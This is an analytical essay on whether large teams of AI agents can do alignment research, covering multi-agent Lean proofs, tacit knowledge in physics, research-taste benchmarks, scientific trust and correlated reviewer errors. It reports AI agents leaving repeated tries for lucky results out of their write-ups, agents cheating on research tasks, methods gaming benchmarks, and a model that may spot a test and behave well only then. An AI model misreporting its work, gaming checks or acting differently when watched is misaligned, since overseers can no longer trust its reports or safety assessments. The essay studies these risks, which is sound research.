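According to Anthropic, the agents had some early success but then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, had built with collaborators at Columbia University. Peng's laboratory at Columbia, DAPLab (2026), describes the platform's main idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs.

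Suppose a theorem A follows from two smaller statements, B and C. An agent can prove that B and C together imply A without knowing whether anybody has proved B or C. It posts both statements on the platform, where a second agent picks up B and a third picks up C. If B is hard, the second agent can split it again. An agent looking for work asks the platform which statements are still open. An agent can use B without reading the proof or asking who wrote it and whether they are reliable.

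This removes most of the coordination that scientists at different universities find difficult. The statement specifies everything one piece of work needs from another, and Lean automatically tests whether the piece is finished. A new agent does not need to talk to the others, so the number of pairs of agents hardly matters. The platform also kept each statement and its proof in separate files, which saved computing time. It included a description in ordinary language so that agents could find and reuse what others had proved.

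The agents still had to coordinate over the statements they were proving. Lean rejects a bad proof of B, but it does not detect that B is false, so an agent could waste a day trying to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the project, records that other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one agent approved a false statement, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had reasoned about but not calculated. On the ninth day, agents found and corrected a false statement just after ten in the morning, and before one o'clock they had finished the whole branch of the proof that depended on it.

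Checking pieces separately can miss circular reasoning. If one agent proves A by assuming B and another proves B by assuming A, each proof is valid, but together they establish neither A nor B. The team therefore planned to check the entire proof, including for circular reasoning, after the platform had marked the theorem as proved.

Anthropic later tried to do without the special platform. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents produced the proof again in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast, with a third as many output tokens. A group of that size contains 499,500 pairs, but instead of talking in pairs, the agents claimed tasks and shared notes through an ordinary database and combined their files with Git, a standard program for tracking changes to code. One lead agent divided the work among the other 999.

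This shows that such a large team can work together with fairly simple tools when the task suits it. It doesn't cleanly measure what extra agents can do, because the agents ran a newer model and started with 47 theorems from the earlier proof and a list of 60 statements to prove. Computing resources were a more persistent limit. Martin reports that when agents shared a single machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents ran out of memory, disk space or processing power and had to stop or restart. Each of the 1,000 agents therefore got its own virtual machine.

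In another project, 30,000 agents running an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, formalised a whole graduate-level textbook on algebraic combinatorics in Lean within a week. The book is more than 500 pages long. These agents too worked in parallel on shared code and combined their changes through version control.

In both projects the agents were formalising mathematics that people had already worked out. The agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem followed a published simplification of Wiles's argument, so they had the main stages before they began. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project to formalise the same theorem, admired the achievement, but The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from it. A team working on an unsolved problem has to work out how to divide it as well as complete the parts, and may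 discover halfway through that it divided the problem badly.

### Which alignment tasks divide as cleanly?

A few alignment tasks have an interface and a test close to those of formal proof, and others have nothing like either. The ratings below are inferences from how the tasks work, not measurements.

| Alignment task | What agents can pass to each other | Automatic test | What the test can miss |
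|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem about an idealised AI system | A formal statement | Proof checker | Whether real systems meet the assumptions |
| Write software for an experiment | A program with specified inputs and outputs | Tests of the code | Errors that nobody thought to test for |
| Search for a better training method | Training code and its score | Benchmark | Methods that game the benchmark |
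| Search for prompts that make a model misbehave | The prompt | Run it again | Whether the reply is really harmful |
| Explain what part of a model computes | A claim about what changing that part will do | Change it and measure | Other explanations that predict the same result |
| Decide which risks deserve attention | An argument | None | Everything |

The theorem is the only item with an interface and test as good as those in the Fermat project. A theorist who wants to know when a machine gains nothing by disabling its off switch could write the conditions in Lean and set a thousand agents to work on the proof. The search tasks have a weaker test, but the agents depend on each other so little that this may not matter for coordination. One agent's failed training method doesn't damage the next agent's attempt, and a shared forum lets them copy whatever works, though they might all copy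 a method that scores well on the benchmark without solving the underlying problem.

Alignment projects get harder to divide when they combine several of these tasks. In a project on whether a model deceives its users, one agent might collect examples of deception, another train a classifier to detect them, and a third use the classifier to compare two models. If the first agent counts lies told by characters in a story as deception, the classifier will learn to detect fiction as well as deceit, and the comparison may favour whichever model writes fewer stories. The programs all run and the classifier scores well on the first agent's examples, so no automatic test reveals that the agents mean different things by "deception".

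A team could prevent this by agreeing on a definition and a set of difficult examples before dividing the work. These would give the agents something closer to an exact interface, but people would probably have to write them, or at least check them carefully. In the clinic, three written instructions were enough because everybody knew what a successful appointment was. So far, researchers agree much less on what counts as deception by a model.

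The difficulty of coordination should also depend on who owns the agents. A company can give all its agents the same goal, lead and database. Alignment researchers at different universities and companies might send their own agents to share a computing cluster, each with its own user's deadlines. That would recreate the overnight queue in which most of a large team never acted. A lead agent would probably help, but the researchers would first have to agree whose experiments it should prioritize.

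## What knowledge could not be sent in writing, and do AI systems lack it?

Written instructions fixed much of what went wrong in the agents' clinic, but they help only when somebody knows what to write, and scientists often don't. The sociologist Harry Collins studied two groups of physicists who struggled to reproduce work that others had described in print. They lacked tacit knowledge, and an AI system that has read every paper in a field may lack it too.

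### A laser that nobody could build from the papers

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got much beyond half that pressure, because electricity passing through dense gas tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly. The laser was fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed seven British laboratories as they tried to build their own. He interviewed scientists at all seven, and later at five North American laboratories involved in passing on the technique.

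Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser using written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had gained a member of its staff. In four of the twelve links he traced, someone moved between laboratories for a long period.

Secrecy was part of the reason. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article contains enough to prove you have done something, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, which protected their secrets quite well because the visitors did not know what to ask.

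But openness would not have been enough, because the people with working lasers didn't fully understand them either. One scientist had four mutually contradictory theories of how the device worked. At one laboratory, success depended on an electrical property of the transformer that people had thought insignificant. A visitor from the Canadian laboratory noticed this only because of his earlier experience.

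Written information could also mislead. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining, which another laboratory found impossible. A third laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape and a fourth had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of their lasers worked. Another group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not find out why it failed, and gave up.

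Collins left open the possibility that papers could be enough. Somebody might reinvent the laser, and later articles were more detailed. One included scale drawings and the manufacturers' part numbers, but when scientists at a university laboratory set out to follow it, they first phoned its authors to ask whether the tolerances were right.

### Measuring sapphire in Moscow and Glasgow

The second case, which Collins described in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), lasted much longer. For about twenty years, a team at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals keep vibrating for an exceptionally long time once they start. Physicists elsewhere wanted such crystals for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors but could not reproduce the result until the summer of 1999.

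The quantity in dispute was the quality factor, Q, which measures how slowly a vibration dies away:

Q = π × frequency × decay time

The decay time is how long the vibration takes to shrink to about 37 percent of its original size. The small crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second. At that frequency, the best Western result, a Q of about 5 × 10⁷, means a decay time of almost seven minutes, and the best Russian result, 4 × 10⁸, means almost an hour.

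To measure Q, a physicist hangs a crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating with an electric field and uses a laser to time how long the vibration takes to die away. Friction in the thread or the clamp that holds it drains energy and makes the measured Q lower than the crystal's true Q. Most of the skill is in preventing these losses.

A group from Glasgow visited Moscow for a week in 1998, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Chekhov then spent a week in Glasgow, but they still did not get a high Q. Chekhov returned the following summer, and after another week and 90 hours in the laboratory, they measured a Q above 10⁸. A member of the Glasgow group who had been present for that measurement later repeated it at Stanford with no Russian in the room.

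The physicists said they had mainly learned patience. When several runs gave the same Q, they used to accept it as the crystal's true value. Chekhov would go on making tiny adjustments for days before he believed it. Without watching him, they could not have known that the experiment was supposed to be this hard.

It was also possible to succeed without personal contact. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had reproduced the Russian result independently, using tungsten wire instead of thread. But this took twenty years, which is a long time to wait for a technique that was already in use.

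### Five kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins used the case to distinguish five kinds of knowledge that people can pass on by working together:

- *Concealed knowledge* is what people keep secret or journals have no room for. The Glasgow group pumped air out of the chamber for about two and a half hours before each run. Chekhov took half as long, because a poorer vacuum was good enough for trial runs. Scientists rarely mention such details in a published report.
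- *Mismatched salience* means that two groups pay attention to different things, so that one doesn't think to mention a detail and the other doesn't think to ask. Chekhov used a very short thread, which was less likely to vibrate in time with the crystal and absorb its energy. The Russians had published a diagram showing a short thread, but a reader could easily take it for a rough sketch.
- *Ostensive knowledge* has to be shown. The thread needed a little grease. With too much the crystal wobbled, and with too little the thread stuck and slipped. The Russians had mentioned pork fat in print, but no words describe the right amount. One physicist in Glasgow judged it by looking at the band of grease on the crystal.
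- *Unrecognised knowledge* is something people do without realising that it matters, and that others pick up from them as a habit. Collins places parts of the clamping and greasing here. Chekhov sometimes greased a thread by running it over the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group copied him, and found by trial and error that only some people's skin produced the right grease.
- *Uncognizable knowledge* is like the ability to speak one's native language in well-formed phrases without knowing how. People acquire it by unconscious imitation. Collins found no example in the sapphire case, because both groups already shared the same broad language of science.

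The first two kinds could have been sent in a letter. Someone could have learned by letter that short threads work better, and needed to be in Moscow only to find out that thread length was worth asking about. Unrecognised knowledge can be written down once somebody discovers what matters. Ostensive knowledge is harder to write down, though a photograph with a good explanation might have helped a little, and someone may eventually build equipment that applies the grease automatically. Only the fifth kind may be impossible to write down, and philosophers disagree about whether it will always be.

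These categories overlap, and Collins put the greasing under three of them. They are most useful as a list of reasons a description might fail, because each reason has a different remedy.

### What alignment researchers know but don't publish

Alignment research probably has counterparts to most of these, but nobody seems to have studied its laboratories as Collins studied physicists, so the comparisons here are inferences.

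Unreported failures are the clearest example of concealed knowledge. Suppose a researcher tries eleven ways of detecting when a model is lying, all of which fail, before a twelfth works. The paper describes only the twelfth. A model trained on published papers learns what worked, but not which eleven ideas to avoid or how long it is sensible to keep trying. Competing companies may also hold back details of their methods. Researchers and companies could write all of this down if they were willing.

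Mismatched salience is likely when a small detail of an experiment has a large effect. One example may be the single-letter answers that Wen and colleagues suspected had spoiled their trial on a commercial model. Authors can mention such a detail in an appendix without knowing that the result depends on it.

Researchers also learn to read model behaviour. Someone who has read thousands of conversations with a model may notice that a refusal is oddly worded and suspect that the model has recognised the test. They might struggle to state a rule but could point to ten examples. This is ostensive knowledge, and AI systems have an advantage over the Glasgow physicists in acquiring it, because a transcript with the suspicious sentence marked can go directly into a model's context window, while a band of grease could not be shown in a letter.

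Research taste, the skill of judging which questions, experiments and results are worth pursuing, probably mixes several kinds of tacit knowledge. If much of it cannot be written down, that would help explain why scientists who worked far apart conceived less research together. Researchers have tested how much research taste AI models have, and the results seem to conflict.

### Can models recognise a good proposal?

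*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, each scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale by a researcher who was strongly confident.

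Other researchers' scores agreed with these labels an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are among the leading models on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance here, so being good at other work evidently doesn't guarantee agreement with alignment researchers.

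The human figure of 77 percent is also less impressive than it looks, because it applies to the clearest cases, after people had talked them over. Baig and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time before any discussion. Replying to comments on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one of its authors accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers do after a discussion.

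The recorded discussions give some idea of what the researchers' taste consisted of. In 17 percent of cases, they disagreed because one had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent because one did not know about relevant earlier work. Better writing or a literature search could fix those. In 21 percent, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. The most common cause, at 23 percent, was that they had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise. These expectations probably come from experience, as Chekhov's did. But Chekhov's were right, and when two alignment researchers have opposite expectations, at least one of them must be wrong.

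Part of the models' failure had a simpler cause. Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. The researchers and the models were both instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did anyway. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the labels 69 percent of the time. That implies it agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs.

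They also tried to teach models the researchers' taste by giving them written examples of earlier judgements. This helped some models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others, such as Claude Opus 5. Models often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked, instead of why one proposal was better. A new student might do the same at first, but could then ask questions.

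Models seem to have similar trouble when they write proposals themselves. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals with the work of human researchers in four areas of computer science, including automated research. The AI proposals fell well short of the human communities' taste. Originality doesn't seem to explain the gap. The test rewards resemblance to human papers, which could penalise original ideas, but experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI also gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas no human paper shared. They judged the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in their chances of success.

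### Can models choose good experiments?

The best model did better than human experts on *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a different test with a similar name. *TasteVal* gave models a research problem and measured how well they chose experiments. The eight tasks were in AI research generally, but one area they covered, making models resist adversarial prompts, is close to alignment.

Jaffe and Sherburn separated taste from programming skill by dividing the work. The model under test described an experiment in words. A second model, the same one in every run, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results, including a score for any solution it produced. The first model then chose the next experiment, and so on for up to 40 hours of chip time. Human experts worked under the same conditions. The measure was:

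compute multiplier = chip time the expert needed to reach a score ÷ chip time the model needed to reach it

If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, but each attempted only some of the tasks, so the model was compared with the best of a handful of attempts at each task, not the best of 24. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly because of the experts' salaries.

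So at least one model is very good at deciding what to try next, but it may be worse at deciding what a result means. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, a slightly weaker model, rarely repeated an experiment. In this it resembled the Glasgow group, which accepted a number too soon before Chekhov's visit.

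The tasks did not require much originality either. An AI model sorted 540 of the models' chosen solutions by novelty. None of these, and no human solution, reached the top category, which is for solutions with a component that does not exist in the literature. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems in advance, so their test does not measure whether a model can find a problem worth solving.

High benchmark scores are also a poor guide to performance on less tidy work. Hong reported that in Epoch AI's November test, even the two models that top Epoch's index of benchmark results fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

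### When human direction helped

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to the difficult part of alignment research, deciding what to measure. They asked an agent to build a benchmark for AI research agents and improve it over ten rounds. A good benchmark should be difficult but fair, so after each round other models attempted it, and AI judges checked whether it was valid, correct and solvable.

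When the agent chose its own topic, it produced a benchmark that was far too easy, on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. The team then asked for a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if authors have answered a reviewer's criticism. Opus 5 scored 83.1 on the version the agent built from a human's one-sentence description, and 65.9 on the version it built from detailed instructions and a chosen list of sources. On a second benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, detailed direction lowered Opus 5's score only from 90.7 to 84.4.

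Human advice also helped a stalled run produce a harder benchmark. The agent was building a benchmark to test whether models could repair faults that quietly make training worse. After five rounds the tasks were still too easy, so Li and colleagues continued the run in two versions. In one, a human told the agent to set longer tasks, use complete files instead of extracts, and grade repairs by how the repaired program behaved. The agent's own model scored 64.2 on the benchmark made with this advice and 88.1 on the one made without it.

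Li and colleagues conclude that human input still matters most when the idea is being formed, especially if it includes concrete directions. Their evidence is thin because the comparison without any human help is a single run on a topic the agent chose. They also supplied the detailed instructions and the list of sources together, so either could have made the difference.

The useful advice in this study could be written down. "Use complete files" is like Chekhov's short thread, because anybody can follow it once they know it matters. It is encouraging that an experienced person could put the knowledge the agent lacked into a few sentences, but that person had to look at the agent's work first.

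### Why models can beat experts and still guess

These results are consistent with each other if models develop good taste mainly where experiments return a score. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, a badly chosen experiment produces a poor score within hours, and the model can try something else. Someone choosing between two safety proposals gets no such feedback. Even the researchers whose opinions served as the correct labels did not find out whether their preferred proposals would have worked.

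The same difference affects how models learn. A company can train a model on thousands of scored problems and reinforce whatever raised the score. To train it to choose research directions, the company would need people's judgements, which are expensive and, going by the 53 percent agreement, often inconsistent. The *TASTE* author who replied on LessWrong expects models to become much better at research that is easy to check, but is unsure how far this will carry over to research that isn't.

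Chekhov's skill fits the same pattern. He could not have described all of it, but the Glasgow physicists could see that he had it, because the Q went up when he adjusted something and down when they did what he had warned them against. They could also check their own progress by measuring the Q. People can learn tacit knowledge if the apparatus quickly reveals their mistakes. But when an alignment researcher picks a problem that turns out not to matter, it may take years for anybody to notice.

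Jaffe and Sherburn tested the explanation more directly by hiding the score on four of their tasks. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both drops are roughly what the explanation predicts, but with only four tasks, neither is statistically significant. The experts could see their scores, so the hidden-score figures understate how the models would compare with experts who could not. The models partly made up for the missing score by building their own tests.

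The benchmark-building study fits less well. Its agent got a score after every round and still needed advice, but the score measured difficulty, which is only part of what makes a benchmark good. By contrast, when automated researchers had well-chosen benchmarks to aim at, starting from a human idea made no detectable difference. A score may therefore be able to replace human taste, but only after someone with good taste has chosen what to measure.

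### Do complete records make AI's work less tacit?

There is a good argument that tacit knowledge will matter less as AI does more of the research. A physicist's manual skill leaves no record, but an agent works in text, so a laboratory can save every instruction, program, result and failed run, along with the reasoning the agent wrote down. Other researchers could look up details such as the quality of the vacuum without having to visit. Chekhov could be in only one laboratory at a time, but if one agent learns something useful, a program can copy its entire record to a thousand others.

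Such records would also show how many attempts a result took at first and how many it usually takes now. Collins suggested that experimenters report both numbers in their papers, so that others know how long to keep trying. Few scientists want to go back through their notebooks to count, but a simple program could count the attempts in an agent's project.

This argument is convincing for concealed knowledge, at least within one organisation. It is weaker for mismatched salience, because a reader with a complete record may still not know which part matters. Li and colleagues collected 169 records of agents cheating on research tasks, and in most of them the team had inserted the cheating. A typical record contained 264 commands and more than a million characters, and usually only one command was a cheat. Claude Opus 5, the best of the models they tested at finding the cheating commands, scored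 about 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. An honest agent's crucial choice could be just as hard to find, particularly if the agent had not recognised its importance.

The records also mostly show people what the agents did, but the knowledge that agents seem to lack is in the heads of experienced researchers, who don't write down every idea they reject. A laboratory could record more of this knowledge, as Baig and colleagues did when they transcribed their researchers' arguments. It could then give an agent the transcripts and test whether the agent judged new proposals better. If it did, much of what researchers call taste would turn out to be knowledge that could have been written down.

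## How did distant scientists come to trust each other's results, and can they trust AI's?

A scientist who relies on a distant colleague needs to trust the colleague to deliver the work, report results correctly, and not take credit for other people's work. Similarly, according to the LTER summary of the Science of Collaboratories project's theory, participants should trust each other to be reliable, produce high-quality work, and have each other's interests at heart.

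A colleague can deserve one of these kinds of trust without the others. A careful rival may report every measurement correctly but rush to publish someone else's idea, while a generous friend may promptly send faulty data. Ordinary management can handle most problems with delivery, but problems with credit and accuracy needed other remedies.

### Rules about data and credit

Birnholtz and Bietz (2003), in *Data at Work*, studied how earthquake engineers, HIV/AIDS researchers and space physicists used and shared data. HIV researchers were often open about their laboratory techniques but almost never shared unpublished data. When several projects discussed jointly funding collaboratory facilities, a top priority was keeping the others from seeing their data, "because they are competitors".

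Birnholtz and Bietz explain this reluctance with an imaginary engineer who has tested two concrete columns. She plans to compare them herself, and would lose a publication if somebody else did it first. She would also be embarrassed if an outsider found something important about the concrete that she had missed. But she would happily share her readings from the steel bars inside the columns, because they aren't relevant to her question. Scientists in her position prefer to finish a first analysis and then share the data only with people they trust. Many real earthquake engineers were willing to let anyone watch graphs from a live experiment, but wanted to keep the numerical files private for at least six months.

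Some collaboratories wrote rules to deal with these worries. Finholt reports that the space physicists who used UARC and SPARC agreed on "rules of the road" for public data, which covered the right to publish first and how to share credit with others, such as instrument owners. One community of brain researchers required scientists to sign a covenant before using its collaboratory, with particular attention to protecting younger researchers from being scooped by senior ones. Finholt doesn't say how often anybody broke these rules, so they are better evidence of what scientists feared than of whether the rules worked.

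Space missions have kept the custom. The Van Allen Probes' *Data Policy*, for a pair of NASA satellites that studied Earth's radiation belts, requires each instrument's lead investigator to make the scientific data public. It also asks users to consult that investigator about appropriate uses and to check that they have the latest version. This should help with accuracy as well as credit, because the person who runs an instrument is likely to know its faults. TRACERS, a more recent mission, forbids team members to share unreleased data with outsiders without permission.

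Another approach is to reward sharing. According to MIT Technology Review's *Rules of the Collaboratory Game* (2004), a large project on how cells communicate treated data contributions as publications so that taking part would not hurt scientists' careers.

An AI agent doesn't need publications, so it has no career reason to scoop anybody. But a researcher who gives it an unpublished idea may have to trust the company that runs it not to use the idea. A contract could deal with this much as the brain researchers' covenant did, but it is harder to write a rule that makes results correct.

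### How earthquake engineers judged other people's data

Scientists can sometimes judge a result without knowing much about the person who produced it. For *Reusing scientific data*, Faniel and Jacobsen (2010) interviewed 14 earthquake engineers and surveyed 117 about using colleagues' data. The engineers mostly wanted the data to test their own computer models, so they needed to know exactly what had happened in an experiment.

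Engineers first checked whether the data were relevant, usually by looking at a journal article or asking a colleague. To understand the data, they used their own experience, help from others and, most importantly, the documentation, which could run to hundreds of pages and include photographs of the damage.

They also used it to decide whether to trust the data. In earlier studies of other fields, such as botany, scientists had relied on the reputation of whoever collected the data. The earthquake engineers instead retraced how their colleague had collected, processed and analysed the data. They wanted to know whether the documentation described the errors and what the team had done about them, and weren't especially worried that something had gone wrong during the experiment. This seems sensible, since these experiments take two or three years and a report without any mishaps has probably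 left some out.

Documentation is less useful when a result depends heavily on local conditions. Birnholtz and Bietz describe an HIV test in which a technician counts dark spots to see whether a patient's immune cells respond to part of the virus. How many spots count as a response depends on the patient's general health, the chemicals, the laboratory's quality control and other factors. Outside researchers often had to visit the laboratory to understand the data. According to the abstract of a later study, published by The Living Library, most scientists who wanted to reanalyse other people's data or combine it with their own preferred to collaborate with the people who had created it.

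*Supporting Scientific Collaboration* (Jirotka, Lee and Olson, 2013) describes a similar difficulty in a British project on breast screening. The project's original plan treated sharing data between institutions as largely unproblematic, but researchers who watched radiologists at work found that screening depended on the social life of the clinic.

AI agents should do well by the earthquake engineers' standard, because a laboratory can save everything they do. An engineer could check an agent's write-up for the failed runs and the reasons it gives for discarding them. But the agents in Epoch AI's test mostly left out of their write-ups that they had tried repeatedly for a lucky result. A reader would find such an omission only by comparing the write-up with the saved log.

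### Did trust predict success?

Trust may matter less to the success of a collaboration than scientists assume. *Trust, conflict and performance in scientific collaborations* (Shrum, Chompalov and Genuth, 2001) studied 53 collaborations in physics and related sciences and found no relationship between trust and performance. Trust was also no higher in projects that grew out of existing relationships. Projects with more trust had less conflict, which may be why scientists value it.

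Shrum and colleagues think the way a project organises interaction between its teams matters more. They suggest that bureaucratic organisation can divide a collaboration so thoroughly that its members hardly need to work together. One team might build a detector and another analyse the readings, with an agreed format for passing data between them. Each team still depends on the other to do its part, but they don't need much personal trust.

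Studies of other kinds of team have found a stronger link between trust and performance. ScienceForWork's *Trust* summarises a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies. Teams whose members trusted each other tended to achieve more, though the relationship was weakest when members could work fairly independently, which fits Shrum and colleagues' account of physics. In *The Effects of Conflict, Trust, and Task Commitment on Project Team Performance*, a study of 80 student project teams, trust had only an indirect relationship with performance.

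Trust therefore seems to be a poor predictor of success in large scientific projects. However, the 53 collaborations had all formed, so the sample would exclude groups whose members distrusted each other too much to begin. These studies also measure how much people trusted each other, not whether that trust was justified. Whether trust is justified matters more for AI research, because a team can work happily with an agent and still publish its mistakes.

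### How AI research could mislead without any intent to deceive

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that AI agents could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe, even without trying to. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, that is, not pursuing a hidden goal.

In one plan, each generation of AI helps to make the next one safe. AI agents and people do alignment research, then combine their findings into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. If the probability is high enough, the company deploys the new model, which then helps to assess its own successor. A mistake at one stage could therefore affect every later one.

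A safety assessment requires some tasks that are hard to supervise. A task can be easy to supervise even without a clear scoring rule. For example, people reliably recognise a bus in a photograph, although it is difficult to define precisely what a bus looks like. Bowkis and colleagues think that judging what a body of experiments implies about a future AI is much harder, because people may consistently get it wrong without noticing.

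Researchers can't avoid such judgements by measuring safety directly, because it would be reckless to put a powerful AI in a position to cause a catastrophe just to see what it did. They have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then decide how much these reveal about the system they care about.

Training can make the resulting errors hard to notice. If human reviewers tend to approve a certain kind of faulty argument, an agent that learns from their approval will learn to produce it, even if the agent can't recognize the fault. Agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues describe an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py". The file name may reveal the test to the model, which may then behave well, and a reviewer who looks only at the results will be reassured.

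Even correct studies can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose agents write ten papers supporting the safety of a new model, and all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and the papers provide no evidence in that case, then ten papers leave the same 10 percent doubt as one. Anyone who counted them as ten independent pieces of evidence would be far too confident that the model is safe. Agents with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the same training data may share many such assumptions, including some that nobody has identified.

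Other sciences have recovered from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and abandoned the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this kind of correction, because a company might discover its mistake only after deploying a dangerous AI.

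### What ten agreeing reviewers are worth

Correlated errors are mistakes that several researchers or agents share, and they make agreement weaker evidence than it appears. A standard formula gives the number of independent reviewers who would provide as much evidence as a group whose errors are correlated:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of reviewers and r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if r is 1, the reviewers always err together. Ten reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent reviewers. A hundred would be equivalent to 1.98, and adding more could never bring the total above 2.

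The formula comes from the statistics of averaging estimates. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance, a measure of random error, by n. If the errors have correlation r with each other, the variance falls only to (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n of its original size, because averaging doesn't cancel the mistakes that reviewers share.

Researchers have measured these correlations in AI models that judge other models' answers or label text. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39 and were worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong at once on about 5 percent of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on less than one item in the whole test. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, so a unanimous verdict was much weaker evidence than agreement among ten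 independent judges would have been.

These results support the claim that AI errors are correlated, but the judges were not reviewing alignment research, where the correlation could be higher or lower. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI research to be more correlated than human research, and testing that requires a comparison with people. In *TASTE*, alignment researchers agreed only about half the time before discussing the proposals. Some of them must be wrong when they disagree, but people who disagree that often are unlikely to share most of their mistakes.

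### Can different models catch each other's mistakes?

Having a different model check the work helps somewhat. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. By the formula, ten reviewers with a correlation of 0.37 are worth 2.3 independent ones, and ten with a correlation of 0.24 are still worth only 3.2.

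Models from different companies can share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that general language models and specialised models for making judgements made correlated errors. Some of these may have come from the reference answers instead of the models, because the human raters who supplied the answers sometimes disagreed or followed unwritten conventions.

A model also has trouble checking the work of a better model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same provider or family, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves. An older, trusted model may therefore be a poor judge of a more capable new one, because it misses errors they share and rejects correct answers to questions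 it would have got wrong.

Replication is more useful than a second opinion. A different model that repeats an experiment produces new measurements, much as the Glasgow physicists did when they measured the Q of sapphire themselves. Those measurements could show that the original result came from a programming error or a lucky run. But if both models use a test that doesn't measure honesty, they will agree on the result and both be wrong about what it means.

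### Scored problems, hidden tests and human audits

Another reply is that much alignment research isn't hard to supervise. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith (2025) thinks a lot of it resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. But he also thinks some kinds may be especially hard to evaluate, so he disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than it might seem.

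Anthropic's experiment on ten alignment failures supports Carlsmith's optimism about the easier kinds, because people could check the results without understanding how each agent had found its method. But people had chosen the benchmarks and still had to decide how much the improvements mattered. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to do most of this work at first. They worry more about a later stage, when agents also invent the measures, because every method that agents develop to score well on a flawed measure may inherit its flaw.

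Held-out tests, which researchers hide from the agents, give some protection against gaming. They confirmed the agents' gains in the ten-failures experiment but missed some of the shortcuts in Anthropic's earlier one. A hidden test can expose a method that works only on particular questions, but not one that exploits a weakness the hidden questions also have.

People could also audit a random sample of the agents' research. How well this works depends on how often they notice flaws. Suppose 5 percent of the agents' papers contain a serious flaw and an auditor checks 60 papers. An auditor who never misses a flaw has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If the auditor notices only one flaw in ten, the chance falls to 26 percent (1 − 0.995⁶⁰). Finding nothing wrong would then be weak evidence that the papers were sound.

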